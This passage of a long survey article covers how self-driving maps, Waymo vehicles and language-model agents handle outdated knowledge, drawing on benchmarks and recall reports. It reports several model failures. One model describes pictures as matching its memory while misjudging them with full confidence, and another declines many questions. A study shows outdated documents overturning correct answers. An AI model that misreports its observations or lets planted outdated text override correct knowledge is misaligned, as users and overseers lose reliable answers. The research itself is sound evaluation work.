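But suppose builders have taken down the wall, and the scanner is now measuring another wall three metres behind it. The readings are correct, but the program discards them on this trip and every later one because they contradict the map. The car still finds its position from other walls, so nothing seems to be wrong, and the map stays out of date however many times the scanner measures the change.

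The smaller the stated error of an outdated map entry, the harder the entry is to correct. If the program had allowed for an error of two metres in the wall's predicted distance, the same reading would have scored 2.2, and the program would have accepted it and moved its estimate to 12.9 metres. Lambert and Hays warn that a vehicle that treats its HD map as a fixed starting point may make confident but incorrect assumptions about its surroundings.

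When a sensor reading contradicts a map entry, the program can leave the reading out of its position estimate but record it against that entry. If the map is right and errors are independent, five rejected readings in a row for one wall would occur about once in 3.2 million tries. Rejections on different days are much stronger evidence that the map is wrong than rejections a tenth of a second apart, which a single puddle can cause.

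Other readings help identify why the measured distance to the wall doesn't match the map. If the car is three metres behind its estimated position, everything ahead will seem three metres too far away, not only the wall. A van parked in front of the wall would make the reading too short. If only the wall's reading differs from the map, and the laser beam passes through the place where the wall should be, the wall is probably gone.

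*RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sorts the elements of a shared HD map into those that the car's cameras confirm and those that look outdated, and lists new elements separately. The system uses only the confirmed elements to calculate the car's position. It sends the others to a server that updates the shared map for the next vehicle. Leaving out the outdated elements cut the average sideways error in the car's position from 16.3 to 12.5 centimetres.

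### A survival probability for each feature

A program that keeps contradictory readings needs a rule for when to delete a map entry. One failure to see a feature isn't enough reason to delete it, because detectors miss things. Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016) proposed the persistence filter in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*. For each feature on the map, such as a sign or a shelf, the filter keeps a probability that the feature still exists. It lowers this probability as time passes and updates it after each sighting or failure to see the feature.

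The filter needs the hazard rate h and two error rates for the detector: m, the chance that it misses a feature that is there, and f, the chance that it reports one that has gone. At any time t after the latest look, the probability is

P(still there at time t) = exp(-ht) × L / E

The term exp(-ht) is the probability that the feature survives until t, based only on elapsed time. L is the probability of the detector's results if the feature had been there throughout, which is the product of 1 - m for every sighting and m for every miss. E is the probability of those results averaged over every time at which the feature could have vanished. L and E stay the same between looks, so the probability that the feature is still there falls in proportion to exp(-ht).

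Suppose a warehouse robot records a shelf on day 0. Half of such shelves move within 10 days, so h is about 0.07 per day. The robot's detector misses a shelf that is there with probability m = 0.2 and reports one that isn't with probability f = 0.1. On day 10 the robot detects a shelf in the same place. Without this detection, the chance that the shelf is still there would be 0.5. The chance of the detection is L = 0.8 if the shelf is still there, and E = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 overall. The probability that the shelf is still there is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45, or 89%.

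With a constant hazard rate, the robot can update its last probability instead of repeating the full calculation. It multiplies that probability by the chance of survival over the time since the last update. After a sighting, it then multiplies the odds by (1 - m)/f, which is 8, and after a miss, by m/(1 - f), which is 0.22.

| Day | What the detector reports | Probability before the look | Probability after the look |
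|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shelf recorded for the first time | – | 100% |
| 10 | Shelf seen | 50% | 89% |
| 20 | Shelf not seen | 44% | 15% |
| 20, an hour later | Shelf not seen | 15% | 4% |

A robot that deletes features whose probability falls below 10% would now remove the shelf. This result depends heavily on the hazard rate. For a shelf bolted to the floor, with a half-life of 1,000 days, the same four looks would leave the probability at 86%, and the robot would have to miss the shelf four times on day 20 for the probability to fall below 50%.

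If a stack of pallets hides the shelf all afternoon, the second look adds no information. The filter can handle this because Rosen and colleagues let the error rates differ from look to look. When its view is blocked, the robot can set m to 0.9. A miss is then equally likely whether or not the shelf is there, so the odds don't change.

Rosen and colleagues give several ways to choose the hazard rate. A designer can pick a half-life, or estimate a separate rate for each class of object, such as chairs and coffee cups. If the rate is unknown, the filter can average over all rates between two limits. The rate can also vary with time. In an office that closes overnight, it could drop to zero every evening. It could also fall sharply once a feature has lasted for a while, since that feature may well be part of a wall.

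The tests used simulated observations of a single feature, with 100 sequences for each setting, and compared the filter with a rule that relies only on the latest observation. When deciding whether to remove the feature, the filter made fewer wrong removals and missed fewer real disappearances, even with a general-purpose prior instead of the correct one. The simple rule had a smaller average error only when the detector was nearly perfect and visits were rare. In those conditions, the filter's estimated probability that a feature still exists falls between visits, even though most features are still there. The tests show that the method works when the world follows its assumptions, but not how well it works in a real building.

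One of those assumptions is that features never come back. Suppose the shelf is away for repair and the robot misses it 20 times. The odds that the shelf is there drop so low that, after it returns, the robot needs about 15 sightings before the probability passes one half. The filter cannot represent a return, so it has to treat the 20 earlier misses as detection errors. *Perpetua* (2025) lists this among the filter's limits, along with a single survival model for each feature and a prior that somebody has to supply. The paper adds a matching filter for features that appear and estimates the settings of both filters from data.

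Two papers improve the starting estimate. *PreSIST* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to predict how long an object will stay where it is. *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) starts with a rate based on similar-looking objects and adjusts it to each object's history, so two identical chairs can end up with different rates if one moves every day. It also keeps an object's record when the object moves. With a road map, this would let a vehicle lose confidence sooner in a temporary lane layout that changes weekly than in a motorway junction that has not changed in decades.

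### Detecting changes in HD maps

Much of an HD map describes painted markings rather than solid objects like walls and shelves. Repainting a road doesn't change the distances a laser measures, so the car has to interpret its camera images to detect the change.

In 2019, Pannen, Liebner and Burgard published one of the first methods for checking a map against a car's own sensors. It runs two particle filters at once, each of which keeps many guesses about the car's position, moves them as the car moves, and favours those that best match the measurements. According to Lambert and Hays, both filters use the car's motion, but one also uses satellite positioning, while the other also uses the lane markings and road edges that the car's camera detects.

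The camera filter locates the car by matching what it detects to the map, so its estimate is wrong when the map is wrong. If road crews have shifted a lane by two metres, the camera filter matches the new paint to the old lane and puts the car two metres from its real position. The satellite filter does not make this error, but satellite positions can also be off by metres, so the size of the gap between the two estimates is weak evidence by itself. Pannen and colleagues therefore passed both estimates, and how well the measurements fitted them, to a set of simple classifiers that vote on whether the map has changed. This design avoids the outlier trap because the satellite estimate does not depend on the lanes in the map.

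Lambert and Hays then built the first public collection of real map changes. They searched thousands of hours of driving and published 1,043 recordings, averaging 54 seconds, from the six cities where they had counted map changes. More than 200 include a real change, which was too few for both training and testing, so they kept the real changes for testing. For training, they took 799 recordings with correct maps and used a script to alter the maps by adding or deleting a crosswalk, adding a bike lane, deleting a lane line, or changing a line's colour or pattern.

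The best basic model receives a camera image, the map drawn from the same viewpoint, and labels that mark which parts of the image are road, crosswalk or lane line. It decides whether the map still matches the scene. Its accuracy, averaged over changed and unchanged scenes, was 84% on scripted changes and 72% on real ones. Guessing would give 50%. On the real test, it correctly classified 67% of the changed scenes and 78% of the unchanged ones.

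The score on scripted changes is misleading, since it may partly reflect how well a model recognises an altered map. Lambert and Hays also trained a model that received only the map. It scored 54% on real changes but 84% on scripted ones, because it could recognise marks of tampering such as lopsided crosswalks.

Even 72% is far too low for a car to act on alone. A vehicle that tested one image every five metres would raise a false alarm about every 23 metres. Lambert and Hays estimate that a vehicle has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being at a changed place at any given moment, so only about 1 alarm in 6,000 would be correct. They acknowledge that such a model is still far from ready to run on a vehicle.

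A fleet could detect changes more reliably by combining many passes over the same place. With these error rates, about 21 independent passes over a changed spot would raise the estimated probability of a change to one half. The real number would be higher, because vehicles with the same model tend to make the same mistakes in the same places, such as at a faded crosswalk.

### Better training, and the step from detecting to updating

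In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) tested whether training on more realistic map changes would help. They altered maps by hand to resemble how real roads change. When a road gains a lane, for example, its map needs the new lane, new lines and new connections, but a script may change only one of these. When tested on the real changes collected by Lambert and Hays instead of made-up ones, the model trained on scripted changes lost 36.0 percentage points of accuracy, and the model trained on hand-made changes lost 3.5.

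A small loss means that the test on made-up changes predicts real performance, but that performance can still be poor. The models trained on hand-made changes had average accuracies of 64% to 71%, depending on how detailed their labels were. Du and colleagues found similar results for crosswalk changes alone. Their system recognised 48.9% of the real changes, compared with 40.0% for the earlier method, but it was slightly worse on unchanged scenes (66.0% against 68.2%). Its average of 57.4% was better than the earlier method's 54.1% but not far above guessing.

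After detecting a change, the car still has to draw the new road. Wild and colleagues scored their models on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards drawing the right elements in the right places. The models scored 77 to 81 on unchanged parts of the map and 10 to 20 on changed ones. This difference barely shows in an overall score, because most of any map is unchanged. Models trained on very different kinds of alteration all scored between 71 and 78 overall, although only the one with realistic training handled complex changes well. In *SceneEdited*, Lin, Chin and colleagues (2025) found the same gap between detecting changes and updating the map in three-dimensional city maps, and released a city-scale test set for closing it.

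Wild and colleagues' results suggest that cars should keep using a stored map even when it is outdated, rather than draw the road afresh each time. A model that used only cameras scored 39 overall, against 78 for the same model with an outdated map to start from. Much of the gain comes from copying the parts of the map that are still right. This copying is desirable, but it is hard to know which parts are still right.

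None of these experiments covers the closures that send drivers astray. Lambert and Hays rely on the vehicle's object recognition to handle temporary changes. This is sensible, since a vehicle can recognise a traffic cone without a map but can tell that a lane line has moved only by comparing it with the old map. However, the vehicle's response to a closure then depends on recognising the cones and signs and drawing the right conclusion from them.

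### Robotaxis in closed work zones

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to recall its vehicles' software twice in 2026 after failures of this kind. Its recall reports to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describe what the vehicles did.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo vehicles entering freeway construction zones. On 11 April, a vehicle in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. The vehicles did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off the next lane and entered lanes with construction under way. Waymo blamed software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

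These 13 cases are a minimum, since Waymo's safety committee also considered "other events" and ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the software for driverless freeway travel.

The Phoenix zones were planned in advance, but Waymo has not said whether its maps included the closures. If they did not, a working event feed could have kept the vehicles off the ramps even though their cameras failed to recognise the signs.

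The first vehicle to enter a construction zone could not warn the others because it did not recognise the zone.

### A flooded road that the vehicle detected

The other recall concerns a change that the vehicle did notice. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, in San Antonio according to TTNews. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the defect as affecting higher-speed roads, where a vehicle might slow for such water but not stop. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

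The vehicle would pass a test of detection alone, because it had a correct belief about the road in time to act on it. However, the belief changed its speed but not its route. GPT-4o's deaths on the simulated frozen lake after it had removed outdated entries were the same kind of failure.

The two recalls involve three different failures, and a remedy for one does little for the others:

| Failure | Where it happened | What could prevent it |
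|---|---|---|
| The vehicle does not recognise the closure | Phoenix, and possibly the Bay Area | Better recognition of signs and cones, or advance notice of the closure |
| The vehicle recognises the closure but gives priority to another hazard | Possibly the Bay Area | Different weights for the hazards |
| The vehicle recognises the danger but responds too weakly | The flooded road | A stronger response, such as stopping or turning back |

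Better recognition cannot fix a wrong ranking of outcomes. Suppose a car's software estimates a 90% chance that the next lane is closed and a 5% chance of hitting debris ahead if the car stays in its lane. It will change lanes only if it rates hitting the debris as more than 18 times as bad as entering a closed lane. If better cameras raise the 90% to 99%, that threshold rises only to about 20. Software that rates the collision as 50 times as bad will enter the closed lane in both cases. Its estimate that the lane is probably closed is correct, but it greatly underestimates the danger of entering a lane where there may be workers on foot.

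Slowing down is a poor response to deep water, because even a slow car can lose control there. It may look like a reasonable compromise on a fast road, where a car that stops risks being hit from behind.

### What Waymo changed

After the Phoenix cases, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make its vehicles more aware of closures. Those measures did not prevent the Bay Area cases a month later, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 8 June, its Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

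The final remedy addresses more than one of the failures in the table. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better and ranks them higher against other hazards. It also slows the vehicle when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down has little downside, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability than leaving the freeway would be, and it gives the sensors more time to confirm or rule out a construction zone.

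According to NHTSA, Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and to make more use of remote staff when a vehicle enters one. A vehicle that detects it has entered a closed zone could also warn the rest of the fleet, which the vehicles in Phoenix could not do.

The remedy for the flooded road came faster but was less thorough. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related limits and map changes to stop its vehicles from driving at times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood. This keeps vehicles from facing the decision that the vehicle got wrong, but it doesn't change what they do at a flood the restrictions fail to anticipate, such as one from a burst water main on a dry day. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the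 final remedy, which was still in development.

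## Whether language-model agents notice that their knowledge is contradicted

A self-driving car's map is a list of entries that a program can check one at a time. A language-model agent's picture of the world sits in four stores, and each goes stale in its own way:

| Store | Example | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Who runs a certain company | Training ends, and the weights miss every later change |
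| Documents that a search program retrieves for the model | A page of medical guidance | A newer page appears, and the old one stays in the collection beside it |
| Notes from earlier sessions | A friend's payment account | The fact changes between sessions, and the note stays as the agent wrote it |
| Text that the model read earlier in the same session | A settings file that a coding agent opened an hour ago | Another program edits the file, and the agent keeps working from its copy |

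An operator can delete an outdated note or document, but removing a single fact from a model's weights is much harder. A correction usually has to reach the model as text, and the model may still rely on what it learned in training. An outdated document can also override a correct fact in the weights. An agent often has two versions of a fact available, so its behaviour depends on which one it uses.

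### Why a model cannot read off its own cutoff

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. The model has no list of the texts it learned from. When a user asks for its cutoff, it produces a plausible answer, which may come from a sentence its developer trained it to give or from web pages about an older model.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured the knowledge cutoffs of 35 models from their answers to 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. The questions asked for details that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2. The researchers then sorted the scores by event date and used an algorithm to find where the average shifted.

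| Model | Cutoff the developer states | Cutoff the model gives | Measured drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
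| Mixtral 8x22B | None | 2023 | August 2022, February 2023, June 2023 |

GPT-OSS-120B's answer for its own cutoff was September 2021, two years before the measured cutoff. OpenAI states the same date for its older GPT-3.5, so the answer may come from text about that model.

More than half of the models had several drops. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the drops mark separate phases of training, with an early main phase and a lighter one later.

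The results give a reason to doubt that a drop marks the end of a training phase. Twelve models from nine companies had their first drop in February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine companies ended a training phase that month. The questions may get harder at that point, or there may be less of the web data that all the companies use. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined to answer 47% of the questions from its middle period, so part of its drop may be due to caution rather than missing knowledge.

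A model's beliefs can differ widely in age even though it has one official cutoff date. Suppose a certain kind of job changes hands every two years on average, and someone asks Claude Sonnet 4, at its release in May 2025, who holds one of these jobs. The hazard-rate formula gives a 15% chance that the answer is out of date if the model's knowledge of that job runs to January 2025, and a 68% chance if it stops in February 2023.

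A model that declines to answer in effect treats its belief as doubtful. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions and GPT-OSS-120B only 32%. But the prompt told the models to admit ignorance, and many of the questions contained a date. In a separate trial, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain blood lead level in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, looser American limits and did not mention that the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. Nothing in the question hinted that the answer might have changed.

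### What an outdated document does to a correct answer

The usual remedy for an old knowledge cutoff is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the searched collection also contains old versions of documents. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences in which a fact had changed, and turned the changes into 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and at least one outdated answer.

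An ordinary search engine did little to separate current documents from outdated ones. Its first five results included a current document for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. Giving newer pages more weight cut the outdated figure to 50%, but it also cut the current figure to 70%. A page's age is a poor guide here because many old pages are still right.

Each passage carried the date of its last change, and the models were instructed to prefer the most recent information. When Llama 3.1 70B received the right passage and an irrelevant one, it answered 93% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly. When an outdated passage replaced the irrelevant one, it answered 83% correctly and 10% wrongly. The same replacement lowered the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B's share of correct answers from 80% to 56%.

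The order of the two passages also affected accuracy, even though the passages and their dates stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 42% correctly when the newer passage came first and 70% when it came last. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the newer passage first, answering 90% correctly, compared with 75% when it came last.

Dates in a passage help models somewhat to avoid answering from the wrong period. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked models about a past date and gave them a passage about the present, for example a question about the American president in 2007 with a text about the 2024 election. GPT-4o wrongly answered from the passage 15% of the time when the text contained dates, and 40% of the time when the researchers removed them.

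These models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. They counted a failure only if the model had first answered correctly without any document. GPT-5.5 did so on 83 medical questions, but it got 74 of them wrong when each came with a single outdated document.

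A rate that high probably reflects obedience to instructions as well as confusion. The main tests labelled the outdated document as the most current one and told the model to follow it wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge. With a neutral label and no such instruction, an outdated document still overturned 30% of the correct medical answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. Adding the instruction raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Many companies give their assistants a similar instruction to stop them from making things up, so the higher rates are not artificial.

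Ahmed and colleagues also tested 50 cases in which guidance had been reversed and the date it stopped applying was known. They kept the document fixed and changed only the date on which the question was set, from one when the old guidance was right to one when it was wrong. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt gave the date the guidance stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave that date and in all 50 when a small table did.

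The weak response to dates alone is partly reasonable, because a document's age does not show whether its advice has been withdrawn. The strong response to an end date shows that large models can apply an expiry rule. But an end date exists only after somebody has recorded the change, so this finding helps with maintained stores but not with unannounced changes.

### When a later remark undoes an earlier one

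Notes from earlier sessions are easiest to correct when the new statement names the same fact as the old one. *StaleBench* (2026) gives the example of a memory that lists two different teams for the cyclist Peter Sagan. A program can then keep the latest statement about each fact and drop the rest. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) compared a fixed rule of this kind with published scores for GPT-4o, which worked from the text of the history without a memory system. On histories of 64,000 tokens, the rule answered 93% of simple questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 85%. On questions that chain several facts together, the rule answered 73% correctly and GPT-4o answered 13%.

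In *TEPA* (2026), a memory that kept only the latest statement gave 89% correct answers on a short history, compared with 58% for a memory that kept everything. In a test where the facts reversed completely, an agent that could not withdraw its old notes did worse than one with no memory.

This rule works only if the program can tell that two statements describe the same fact. Chao and colleagues built the STALE benchmark around cases where it can't. They used language models to write 400 scenarios, which people then reviewed. In each, a user makes two remarks, and the second makes the first untrue without mentioning it. Chao and colleagues hid each pair of remarks in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, and asked three questions about the pair.

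In their worked example, a user says that they love their daily 10-mile bike ride to the office. Some time later, the same user complains that a doctor wants a leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks. The three questions, 1,200 across the benchmark, test different abilities:

- **Noticing:** does the user still commute by bike? The right answer is no.
- **Rejecting a stale premise:** since the user enjoys the daily ride, which new scenic route could they cycle to work tomorrow? A good answer points out that the user can't cycle at the moment.
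- **Acting on the new state:** the user has to attend a meeting at the office tomorrow morning and asks for the best way to get there. A good answer suggests something like a taxi, although the question mentions neither the leg nor the bicycle.

The table gives the share of good answers, averaged over the two kinds of scenario described below. The models in the first four rows read the history itself, but the full text was too long for GPT-4o mini, so the researchers removed some unrelated conversations for it. The last two rows show memory systems that run on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

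| System | Noticing | Rejecting a stale premise | Acting on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of the plain models. Half of the scenarios change a fact directly, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in a new flat in Portland. The other half change something the old fact depends on, as the cast does. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 92% of the direct changes and 69% of the indirect ones.

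All of the plain models did worst, or close to it, when the question took the old state for granted. Some of this may be a fair reading of the question, since someone who asks for a cycling route presumably believes the user can cycle, and the request is more recent than the remark about the cast. An assistant with good judgment would still mention the cast, because a wrong guess could send an injured person out on a bicycle and a reminder takes only one sentence.

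STALE's larger gap as a measure of detection is that every question concerns a belief that has gone stale. An assistant that doubted everything would do well on the noticing questions, so the scores don't measure how often a system raises false alarms. The grading seems sound. The language model that graded the answers agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample, and most of its mistakes were rejections of answers that people accepted.

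### Stored, retrieved and still not used

The notes LightMem retrieved help explain its failures. For questions about acting on the new state, the notes included the new information 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases were wrong. For questions that assumed the old state, 99% of the answers were wrong even when the notes included the new information.

One user said they were based in Seattle and later described settling into a new place in Austin. When asked directly whether the user still lived in Seattle, the model answered that they had moved to Austin. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it provided them. For that request, the old Seattle note ranked first among the retrieved notes and the best Austin note ranked tenth.

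LightMem's failure began when new notes arrived and it looked up similar old ones. The outdated note was among the top three results in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those notes for an update. It kept both the new evidence and the old note, with equal authority, whereas a car's localisation program that rejects contradictory readings as outliers loses the evidence of change.

CUPMem, the remedy that Chao and colleagues propose, makes the decision as soon as new information comes in. In the example, it would work as follows:

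1. A language model extracts what the new conversation implies about the user's present state and files it in a fixed scheme of ten areas of life. The cast goes under health and mobility.
2. The system gathers old notes that the change might affect. It looks in the same area, in areas that common sense connects to it (here, routine and transport) and in a limited sample of everything else.
3. A language model decides for each old note whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or record that the current state is unknown. The bike commute becomes stale, and the way the user now gets to work may be unknown.
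4. When a question arrives, the system treats only active notes as current. If the question assumes something stale, the system blocks the assumption before the model writes its answer.

The memory system CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was much smaller on the acting test than on the others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on that test without any memory system. Knowing that a user no longer cycles does not tell a model what to suggest instead, and the grader marked vague plans as wrong. CUPMem cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem, and its fixed scheme covers only the kinds of fact its designers anticipated.

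Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, turned the indirect scenarios into a different task, in which one agent leaves a team, four teammates change the shared plans, and the agent returns with its old notes. Their system checks the notes when the agent returns. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 88.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best simpler method. With a Qwen model, it scored 52.3%, compared with 30.0%. The choice of model mattered more than the check, since Gemini 3 Flash scored higher without it than the Qwen model did with it. Because the task is different, these scores can't be compared with the original 55.2%.

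On a smaller set of the same scenarios with the Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used four times as many tokens, about two million per episode. Checking every note against every new event finds more of the consequences, but the agent uses the extra tokens even if nobody ever asks about most of the notes.

Xiong and colleagues also tested for false alarms by keeping the old information valid in half of the cases. A policy of discarding all old notes rejected every item, whether stale or valid. TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information, depending on the model, and rejected more than 98% of the stale information.

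### An old map of a frozen lake

In STALE, a model has to infer the change from a hint, but in Sun and Zhang's frozen lake, described earlier, the agent can see the current grid next to its old list. Sun and Zhang changed 5 to 7 scattered cells, 12 to 16 clustered ones, or two at a time during the crossing. They used 1,800 runs to test how well six models could spot outdated entries, then ran 12,000 attempts at the crossing with four of those models.

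Four of the six models reliably found outdated entries when they received the grid as text, with average F1 scores above 0.88. F1 combines the share of outdated entries found with the share of alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1. When the researchers showed the same grids as coloured pictures, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped by 0.13, GPT-4o's dropped by 0.60 and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067.

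GLM-5.1 called memory entries stale almost as often when the cell had become a hole (4.5%) as when it was still safe (5.0%), so its verdict hardly depended on the picture. Its errors were hard to spot from its answers because its explanations described the picture as agreeing with the memory list, and it reported a confidence of 1.0 for all 6,400 judgments.

The second finding is that an unchecked old list can be worse than none. The death rates below come from attempts with clustered changes and a grid in text form:

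| Model | Unedited old list | After removing entries flagged as stale | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

With the unedited list, GPT-4o's fatal attempts lasted 8.5 steps on average, and its successful ones lasted 14.5. In one fatal attempt, the list still marked a cell as safe after it had become a hole. The agent walked straight to it and died on the ninth step. When that entry was removed, the agent went around the hole and reached the goal.

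Removing flagged entries cut deaths for all four models, but filtering stops helping once something else limits performance. In text, the limit was the choice of steps, as the earlier test with perfect labels suggested. In pictures, it was the flagging itself, and filtering brought no consistent benefit, although Sun and Zhang tested this on only 10 grids.

An agent on this lake can see everything, so its list could only repeat or contradict what was in front of it. That is why having no list was the safest choice for every model in the table. A driver with an old map should also trust the road in view over the map, but still needs the map for roads that are out of sight. The experiment measures the harm of outdated information but not the benefit of having information about places the agent can't see.

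### What stands in for the error estimate

In the earlier car-park example, a fusion program could test the gap between map and scanner because each came with an error estimate. A language model usually receives two sentences without error estimates, so it needs another way to judge the gap between them. The experiments let us check the likely candidates.

The most obvious signal is the model's own stated confidence, but GLM-5.1's can't serve as one because it was always 1.0. Other models gave more varied numbers, but the same number meant different things from different models. When Sun and Zhang asked for a staleness score between 0 and 1, about 80% of the entries that GPT-4o scored at 0.6 were stale, compared with about 35% of those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored at 0.6. For GPT-4o, a yes-or-no question worked better than any of the three cut-offs they tried on its scores.

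An operator can measure an agent's detection errors from outside, as engineers do with a laser scanner. When the grid came as pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92.5% of the "safe" entries whose cells had become holes and 1.4% of those whose cells were still safe, so its flag is 66 times as likely for a hole as for safe ice. If one "safe" entry in ten is wrong, a flag raises the probability that the cell is a hole from 10% to 88%. For GLM-5.1 the likelihood ratio is 0.9, so its flag leaves the probability at about 9% and an operator can ignore it. These ratios hold only for the task on which they were measured. GLM-5.1, for example, was among the most reliable detectors when the grid came as text.

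A model could also use a document's date to judge whether a fact still holds, if it combined the date with an estimate of how often that kind of fact changes. The weak response to dates in the medical and legal questions suggests that models seldom do this unprompted. Ahmed and colleagues examined the internal states of two large models when the prompt did state an end date. They copied the state at the question's date from a prompt in which the old guidance was valid into one in which it had expired, and most of the preference for the old answer carried over. Copying the state at the document's own date had almost no effect. The models can therefore compare dates and act on the result, but they need a clear end date to compare against.

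Without such a boundary, the weight given to old and new information depends on factors unrelated to reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same evidence in all three STALE tests, but its score on direct changes fell from 92% to 30% when the question assumed the old state. Reversing the order of two passages changed Qwen 2.5 7B's score by 28 points, and an instruction to follow the document doubled the rate at which outdated text overturned correct answers. By contrast, a sensor-fusion program's estimate of the distance to a wall does not depend on who asks about it or which measurement arrives first.

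Chao and colleagues found a hint of the cause in two Qwen models by measuring attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input affects the processing of another. When processing the question, the models attended to both the old and the new conversation, but when processing the new conversation, they attended very little to the old one. The models seem to resolve the conflict each time they are asked a question instead of revising the old belief once. Correct answers tended to come with relatively more attention to the newer conversation. Attention is only a rough indicator of what determines an answer, and the researchers don't claim that it was the cause.

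A model may detect the conflict and still not act on it. Ouyang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B separately whether each passage was current. It answered 73% of the questions wrongly when it misjudged both the old and the new passage, but only 4% when it judged both correctly. Recognition and behaviour are therefore linked, although some questions may be easier both to judge and to answer. When the model recognised that the old passage was outdated but not that the new one was current, it still answered 36% wrongly.

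The program around the model can provide part of the remedy. *StateFuse* (2026) describes a memory for several agents that keeps contradictory notes and displays the contradiction, so that a fixed policy can require a check before the agent acts. In its test, agents with this memory completed every task after the check and never acted confidently on a wrong belief. Agents whose memory kept only the latest version acted confidently on a wrong belief in 40% of cases, because their notes showed no contradiction to trigger a check. On ordinary questions about the same kind of conflict, both types of memory gave 97.5% correct answers, so displaying the contradiction helped only when a rule required the agent to respond to it.

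## What an agent can learn from the results of its own actions

An agent with two contradictory notes has a sign that one of them is wrong. More often, it has a single note that nobody has corrected, so it can discover that the note is stale only by acting on it. Whether it discovers this depends on the kind of result it gets.

### Three kinds of feedback

An open failure stops the action, as when a driver reaches a barrier or a program calling a hotel's booking service gets an error message instead of a booking.

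In a mild anomaly, the action works but something about the result is unusual. For example, the reply takes ten seconds instead of one, a field that always had a value is empty, or a room costs three times what it cost last week.

The third kind is an apparent success with the wrong target. When the assistant described earlier paid a stranger, the payment service accepted the transfer just as it would have accepted one to the friend.

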